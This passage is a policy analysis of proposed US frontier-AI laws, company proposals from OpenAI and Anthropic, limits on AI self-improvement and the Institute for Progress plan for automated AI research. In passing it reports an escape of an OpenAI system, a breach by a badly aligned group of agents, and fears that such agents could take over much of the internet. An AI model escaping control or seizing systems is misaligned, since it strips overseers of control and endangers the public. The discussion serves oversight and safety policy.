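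This gives the government a source of warnings other than the developer's own report, but the developer still chooses and hires the assessor, which could lose a client by objecting too often. An assessor could also lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be unsafe. Because the bill largely shields assessors from lawsuits, the threat of losing the license would have to be the main deterrent to careless approvals.

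Assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability into account. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster could pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would find that chance unacceptable. The bill also does not explain how to weigh deaths against commercial benefits, so much would depend on the under secretary's rules.

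### Suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The under secretary would advise, but the Secretary would decide. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users or uses. Because an order could stop development, it could halt a training run, which the Kill Switch Act does not clearly allow.

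The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage and similar kinds of incident, including help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or crimes, and evading control. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so the definition may require less urgency than "imminent" suggests, though companies would argue for the word's ordinary meaning.

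An acceleration in AI research would not be enough by itself. The Secretary would have to connect it to one of the listed kinds of incident, for example by showing that the company's control methods were falling behind. That would be difficult but possible, and officials would not have to wait for an incident.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing that there wasn't time.

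Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The company can ask for a hearing until March 11, and if it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 10. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest, so a decision on April 10 would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order, which requires a full written finding. A final order issued on April 12 would last until July 11. Each renewal could add up to 90 days but would need a new finding based on current facts, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

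The Secretary would have to lift the order early if the company met the conditions stated in it or the risk passed. Until the final order, the company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. In the example, a mistaken order could keep a model offline for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. The Kill Switch Act allows an immediate court challenge but sets no expiry date for orders. A better bill could combine the FRONTIER Act's time limits with the Kill Switch Act's quicker access to a court.

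An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, weights or internal representations, which would prevent a company from evading the order by training a near-copy. But a suspended model used for automated AI research may have designed its successor without supplying the training data, and the Secretary might then have to name the successor separately.

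Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully violated one would face a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not avoid its hearings and deadlines by using another law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could not use export controls this way if its reason was an imminent catastrophic risk.

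If both bills pass, a company could use the same clause to argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act was unenforceable. Such an order would often rest on the same danger, and Lieu and Moran's text lacks the reference to the FRONTIER Act's procedure that the clause requires. Congress would have to add a sentence to one of the bills to prevent that argument.

### Other bills, from reporting to a ban

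Of the other bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act would affect companies least, but its trigger is the most relevant to rapid capability gain because it covers AI that speeds up AI research. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act treats such acceleration as an incident. Officials would at least learn of it from a report while they still had time to respond, though they would need another law to stop it.

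The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models before release. The agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks, so it is a sensible choice for judging whether a model could carry them out, but a less obvious one for judging biological risks. The review could also come too late if a company had already used the model for months in its own research.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model unless they complied. The department would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill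 would not give the department the power to issue emergency orders like those in the two House bills.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already happened | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A developer's refusal to take part in testing |
| Agency | Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce | Energy |
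| Strongest measure | An order to shut the system down | An order suspending development, release and internal use | A ban on release |
| Duration | No expiry date | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Until the developer complies; the program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for willful violations | At least $1 million a day |

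The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, goes furthest, combining a ban on superintelligence with a pause in AI development. It would apply without an official having to find an emergency in a particular case, which would avoid the difficulty of recognizing a dangerous acceleration in time. Congress would also have to accept in advance the losses from stopping, even if the danger turned out to be small.

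### Which state laws would survive

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The sponsors have changed this part of the proposal twice.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it contained a clause restricting state laws for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not have overridden Illinois's new law on frontier models, but that critics were more concerned about future laws. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan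 to oppose a ban on state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposing the freeze on state laws.

The bill introduced in July had no time limit but covered fewer subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published in July, names three existing laws as the clause's targets, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

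On its face, the July clause would not prevent California from adopting its proposed power to halt a model, because shutdown orders aren't on the list. But it would probably prevent the state from requiring independent experts to verify companies' shutdown plans. California might then have the power to order shutdowns but less assurance that they would work.

On November 19 Trahan released a new summary of the bill, which would pre-empt only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that more protective state laws would remain in force. If Congress kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, that deadline would replace SB 53's ordinary 15-day deadline, while the 48-hour deadline proposed in California could stand. Broader comparisons would be harder because a state law might require faster reports from fewer companies,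 and somebody would have to decide whether that was more protective overall. Trahan had not released the full text of the bill by the end of November.

The technology industry wants one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a Washington panel on December 1 that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is stronger for laws on chatbots or hiring software than for the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's main duties fall on developers spending at least $1 billion. The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on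 the association's assumptions about how quickly companies adopt AI and how much more productive it makes them.

Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican legislator on the same panel, accepted a federal role for catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed broad pre-emption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze. The July bill's restrictions would have covered fewer subjects but lasted indefinitely. Fiefia's own bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

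In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress, which makes the wording of any federal bill more important.

### Prospects after the midterms

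Both House bills have sponsors from both parties, which made them unusually promising when they were introduced. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed Lieu's Kill Switch Act. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance, said that no current law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. Steinhauser and Carson had both objected to pre-emption in the June draft, so their support for the Kill Switch Act suggests that they did not oppose federal action itself.

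*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four other sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, two from each party. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape of OpenAI's system as an incident that companies shouldn't keep private. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. The Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee.

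Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Lieu still wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. If he doesn't get one, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Those voters may have been thinking about electricity prices or jobs, so the poll is weak evidence that voters want shutdown orders.

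House Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes if they stay united. In the Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes under the usual 60-vote rule, and they would be far short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. President Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing, so a veto of the stricter bills is plausible. Republican sponsors such as Moran and Obernolte may therefore matter more after the elections than the size of the House majority suggests.

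Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would require companies to report more about safety incidents, disclose their use of recursive self-improvement and have it audited. These changes would make rapid capability gains much easier to detect, but the bill could be harder to pass in the Senate without Obernolte.

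Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He would also let states go beyond the federal rules and has said he would reject a bill that stopped them. His new post gives him influence over which bills the House takes up. He and Trahan could avoid the conflict between their shutdown procedures by agreeing on one text.

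Democrats haven't settled who will handle AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would reduce their authority. Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. They want it to help write bills and, after a serious incident, to collect information for Congress from companies and intelligence agencies. The caucus could help members understand an emergency, but it could not order a company to do anything.

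## What frontier AI companies ask governments to build

The companies these bills would regulate have also published proposals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta criticized SB 1047, a California shutdown bill that was later vetoed. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws such as SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that nobody knew at the time what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. He expected disclosure to provide evidence for better rules later.

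He now thinks the evidence is sufficient. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he considers a potential threat to the financial sector and critical infrastructure. During 2026, Anthropic first supported disclosure, then proposed letting governments block releases, and later proposed a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI's June blueprint proposes a much stronger testing agency that could not overrule developers.

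### OpenAI's mandatory tests

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) outlines a federal law. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and give it access to classified computing. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the company would publish the findings and its response. The company would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, the company could release the model without penalty.

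In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause markup of the blueprint of the same title, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology calls the evaluation rule "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days, and CAISI could evaluate only one model at a time and needed 20 days for each. If three companies submitted models in the same week, CAISI would finish one in time, and the other two companies could release theirs without an evaluation. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. She accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the process is a legitimate aim, but points out that OpenAI's version also removes the only hard stop, and that liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo it.

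The blueprint's proposals on self-improvement are more useful for emergencies. Developers would share measurements of their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The assessors would also examine powerful models that a company uses only internally, which testing before public release would miss.

But there is no agreed way to measure that progress. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the developers' help, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Even with a good measure, CAISI would only advise. If a company reported that its research was running ten times faster, as in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, CAISI would tell policymakers, who would need some other law to act.

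The reporting rule also lacks detail. Companies would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", including dangerous behavior and unauthorized access to weights. OpenAI elsewhere uses "deployments" for internal use too, so the rule might cover an unreleased model, but a company could argue otherwise. The blueprint doesn't set a deadline or specify who would receive the reports. Khan compares the rule with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, for which officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later.

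On incident response, OpenAI asks agencies to study ideas such as "model-containment playbooks" and to identify where they would need more authority. It does not propose a power to order containment. The strongest control it proposes is on the government's own purchases. Federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation.

OpenAI would hand over confidential information, submit to annual audits and accept some delay before a release. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks, leaving one national rule. The blueprint calls for this override "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean once the law has passed or once the new system works. Khan mainly worries about the first reading, because Congress could then override SB 53, which already applies, years before CAISI had the methods to replace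 it.

OpenAI's blueprint also argues that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI progress, but nothing in its recommendations would let an elected official change that pace.

### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which goes further on this point. The *Framework* would cover developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and who each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would test for biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator would have access to their best models and could publish its disagreements.

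Anthropic then sets out possible ways for an agency to act. It could seek a remedy after finding any of four violations:

1. The company hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

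The remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models. In extreme cases, the agency could require a company to restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for any remedy. The agency could take provisional measures against an imminent catastrophe, but they would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Legislators could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk.

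That last restriction could matter a great deal in an emergency, because if intelligence officials learned of a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency would have to find fault with the evaluation before it could act on the model. The framework also includes no power to stop a training run, which the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic presents the framework's powers as options and says that policymakers could start with something lighter. Amodei takes a firmer position in an essay published alongside the framework. He compares AI models to aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse a release that fails safety standards.

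The reporting deadlines are long. Companies would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as under SB 53, and the framework sets no shorter deadline for urgent cases. Theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, which improves on SB 53, but loss of control would still count only after a death or injury. Companies would publish a general risk report every six months, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may need to report more often if progress accelerates.

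Anthropic acknowledges that it has much less to offer on how to respond to an AI system that escapes. It lists detecting such systems, and building infrastructure to contain them or shut them down, as promising subjects for further work. Its proposals for dealing with cyberattacks are more concrete and include a strategic reserve of protective relays, controllers and other slow-to-replace equipment for power and water companies. The reserve would help after an attack whether or not an AI was responsible.

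### Limits on self-improvement

In the same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. Anthropic said that a system able to design its successor by itself did not yet exist and was not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions were ready.

In July 2026, AI industry employees started their own campaign with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase two months later and linked to the letter's website. The letter commits its signatories but not their employers, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic likewise doesn't commit the company. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto credits that resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since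 joined the debate, and its analysis appears in Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

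- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Six METR researchers got this kind of access in mid-October and still had it in late November, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They resemble the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues recommended, but METR is a nonprofit, so the government would hear about a problem only if METR's staff or the company reported it. The second step depends more directly on government because,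 as Amodei concedes, some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He still wanted companies to begin voluntarily, since laws take time (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development should be paced and promised to match the embedded evaluators. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about self-improvement, which happens inside the company before release. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

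*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, makes the more specific request. It lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limits, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, which cites The Hill, the wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it considerably.

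A company that needs 60 days to build each new model, and starts on the next one only when the last can help, would produce about six generations a year. A 90-day wait before it could use each new model would cut that to between two and three. In practice, progress would slow by less because the company would keep working with its older model during the wait, but the newest model couldn't immediately speed up work on its replacement.

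The waiting period has a better trigger than the California proposal to cap self-improvement "without human input", because a company couldn't avoid it by having a person approve each step. The duty would already be in force when a dangerous jump in capability occurred, so nobody would have to declare an emergency. The agency could also extend the wait, which would work as a limited halt order on one use of the model. The word "significantly" is a weak point, because a company could improve a model in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. Embedded evaluators could look for this, but legislators would have to specify how to add up the steps.

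Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait could lengthen over time. The company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that it delayed using one frontier model internally and plans to move another 100 employees to alignment, security and safeguards. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. That fits his argument that a company acting alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, but it means Anthropic hasn't yet tested the rule it recommends.

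Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. But he may accept a conditional stop, since Punto Informatico describes his fifth element as a halt to development when models pass certain thresholds. Zvi, the newsletter writer who reviewed the Center for AI Policy's bill, finds even this too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate", though he notes that Amodei offers the five elements as a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption of state laws.

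| Proposal | Monitoring and reporting | Power to stop or slow a company | What the company would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI tests before release; outside checks on self-improvement; incident reports | None | Confidential data and some time before release |
| Anthropic, June | Independent evaluators; risk reports every six months; incident reports within 15 days | Options for blocking or restricting deployment | The final say over release in the worst cases |
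| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside every frontier company | Limits agreed between companies, with government support | The privacy of its training process, and some speed |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Early use of its best model to build the next one |

### Whether the proposals favor incumbents

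Some critics suspect that companies ask for regulation in order to burden their competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made this accusation after the November essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his view that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and keep others out. China's Global Times had already accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies", although its complaint was about American dominance.

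The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic made its September appeal while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the company went public in November and released two new frontier models that month.

Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to exempt smaller companies, and he cites the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that such exemptions free them from compliance costs. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth, with costs that might fall on a startup just as it becomes able to compete with the leaders. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a company with $100 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending would have no obligations, however large its models. Once it crossed either threshold,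 all the obligations would apply at once, though Congress could soften this by phasing them in.

Another defense of Amodei, which Ojha raises in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, is that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead of Anthropic. This is decent evidence about his motives but weaker evidence about a rule's effects, because even a sincerely meant rule can protect whichever company is ahead when it passes.

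A waiting period for models that advance the frontier is hard to see as a way to keep rivals out, because it burdens the leader most and might not apply to companies that are catching up. Pre-emption and legal protection for cooperation are easier to see that way. OpenAI wants "legal certainty" for developers who share safety information, which Khan reads as a request for protection from antitrust law. Existing protections cover narrow facts about cyberattacks, and she warns that broader protection could let the largest companies coordinate their releases. Amodei's second step would run the same risk unless the government set the limits itself.

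Khan's other remedy is for the government to do the testing. She argues that there are only about five frontier developers, so CAISI could examine their models directly, without a new industry of private assessors paid by the companies. Anthropic also says that government evaluators could eventually replace private ones. For the meantime, it suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best-rated ones to companies at random, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

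## The Institute for Progress plan for automated AI research

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) on August 6, shortly after AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated research. IFP would leave companies alone until their automated research became dangerous, and it wants officials to work out in advance what they would do then. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would apply every time a company trained a significantly better model.

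GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that copies of a capable AI system could add the equivalent of millions more. Fist and colleagues are less sure that this would speed up AI progress. They found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but little evidence that AI was improving faster because of it. In August 2026, Anthropic's own tests suggested an acceleration, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed none. Even full automation might only sustain the current pace if computing power or data ran short.

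The Institute for Progress recommends preparing anyway. In its most worrying scenarios, AI hacking ability would jump every week or every day by as much as it did with Claude Mythos. The institute also fears that an unprepared government would respond to public alarm with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centers.

### If-then pacing

Under IFP's version of pacing, officials would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff away from that research. The company could instead use them to serve more customers, build practical tools from existing AI, make its models safer, or strengthen society's defenses, for example by fixing flaws in widely used software.

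The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and officials have set a threshold at three times the speed of research before automation. The company reaches it and moves 20,000 chips:

| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers and building practical tools | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Research that people direct | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Research that AI systems run | 25,000 | 5,000 |
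| Model safety | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Fixing flaws in public software | 0 | 4,000 |

Before the change, human-directed research advances at the old speed and AI systems add twice that much progress, so the total is 3 times the old speed. If the AI contribution falls by 80%, in line with the chips, the total drops to 1.4 times the old speed. The company would still improve its models 40% faster than before automation, which fits IFP's claim that a paced frontier could move faster than today's. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because researchers tend to run their most promising experiments first. A fifth of the chips could therefore deliver much more than a fifth of the benefit.

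Reallocation would cost a company less than a halt order. The 10,000 chips that move to customers and practical tools can earn money if there is enough demand. The 10,000 that move to safety and public software probably can't, so companies would be more reluctant to move them. IFP suggests that CAISI could subsidize computing for companies' safety teams.

### The missing thresholds

Fist and colleagues don't give any threshold values. They list examples in a footnote and stress that these are not proposals:

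- a set rate of improvement in reasoning from one model to the next;
- an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption standard;
- an AI system that designs and makes an effective biological weapon at low cost;
- one or more incidents in which misaligned models cause a set amount of harm.

Officials could directly detect an acceleration only by tracking the rate of improvement. If they waited for an AI system to break a major encryption standard, they would be responding after the dangerous ability existed.

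Anthropic's own safety policy has a numerical threshold of this kind. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when overall capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly be the cause, rather than, for example, a larger supply of chips. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

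The same week, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The range is too wide to settle the question, because it includes speeds well below and well above the threshold.

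METR could make the estimate only because Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff. Anthropic then redacted much of the published version. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could help others go faster. An official applying IFP's rule would need at least the access METR had, and a way to handle estimates that straddle the threshold.

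### Five criteria for acting now

IFP calls its 23 recommendations "low-regret", meaning that they would be worth adopting even if the danger turned out to be small. Each is supposed to meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
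4. It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The fourth criterion is hard to reconcile with the if-then rule, because the first company to admit crossing a threshold would be the first to give up computing power. The fifth helps explain why IFP is reluctant to propose compulsion. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary for a general audience, Fist and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because a government might carry it out badly.

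### Building the capacity to respond

IFP's largest request on the government side is for Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, four to eight times its fiscal year 2025 funding. IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, proposed a similar budget of $50–100 million. IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size, and would give it a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

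CAISI would also place staff inside frontier companies to follow major research projects and see how the companies use models internally. Unlike METR's evaluators at Anthropic, these staff would work for the government. IFP also wants CAISI to advise on export controls for AI products, so companies might be less open with staff whose reports could lead to restrictions like those on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

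Under the plan, Commerce would lead on frontier AI, and CAISI would give technical advice to the agencies that manage particular dangers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biology, the NSA and CISA cyberattacks, and the Treasury financial risks. Nobody in the plan has the power to order a company to move its chips.

CAISI would then write guidelines for rapid improvement in AI, with input from American and foreign AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would set out the thresholds, the response to each, the human oversight that automated research requires, and the right balance between improving models and controlling them. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of a reallocation. Fist and colleagues don't claim that current automation justifies using such guidelines, and they don't ask the government or companies to commit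 to them. They see the planning itself as the main benefit.

This is a modest result for the plan's central rule, but it would still be useful. CAISI's guidelines could supply the triggers that Wasil and colleagues did not write, and officials could start arguing about the right level before a crisis.

IFP also recommends stronger defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons, including $80 million a year for early detection of new pathogens. Better defenses could also raise the thresholds for intervention. If power companies could patch their software within hours, for example, a model that was good at hacking would do less damage, so officials could let research go further.

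### Checking that others comply

Six of the 23 recommendations concern verification, or ways for companies and countries to check one another's use of computing power without seeing their secrets. IFP describes four methods:

- **Power readings.** Training a model tends to draw electricity in large, synchronized peaks, while serving customers draws less and more evenly. A meter on a data center could help tell them apart.
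- **Spot checks.** An inspector reruns a small sample of a data center's work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
- **Chip reports.** Secure hardware in the chips reports limited facts about the programs they run.
- **AI inspectors.** An AI system that both sides trust examines confidential records, reports only whether the other side broke the agreement, and then has its memory erased.

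Spot checks can work with a small sample. If a company misdescribed 1% of its computing jobs and an inspector reran 300 at random, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one misdescribed job. But these checks would not reveal a data center that the company had kept secret, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing power.

None of this technology is mature, and IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on it, even by an optimistic count. IFP proposes a consortium, co-led by CAISI and industry, to fund research, provide test equipment and build a pilot data center. In one proposed contest, teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

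Even mature methods might verify only part of a reallocation. Meters could show that a company had moved chips from training models to serving customers, unless it disguised its power use. It is much harder to establish whether a research run was making a model safer or more capable. Fist and colleagues concede that compliance with a rule allowing one kind of training only for safety may be impossible to verify, even in principle. If so, the company in the example above could label any research on its 9,000 safety chips as safety work.

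### Whether the plan would hold under competition

Fist and colleagues recognize that every company and country could gain by claiming to manage the risk while carrying on as before. They also expect that limits on American companies alone would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. They propose developing verification so that rivals can make enforceable agreements, extending the American lead so that the United States gives up less by slowing down, and building a government authority that industry and the public trust. They write that managing the pace would be impossible without such an authority.

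The plan estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months, and that tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against copying could, at best, extend that lead to more than two years. A longer lead would help the United States slow down without falling behind China, but it would not reduce competition among American companies, where the leader may be only weeks ahead of the next.

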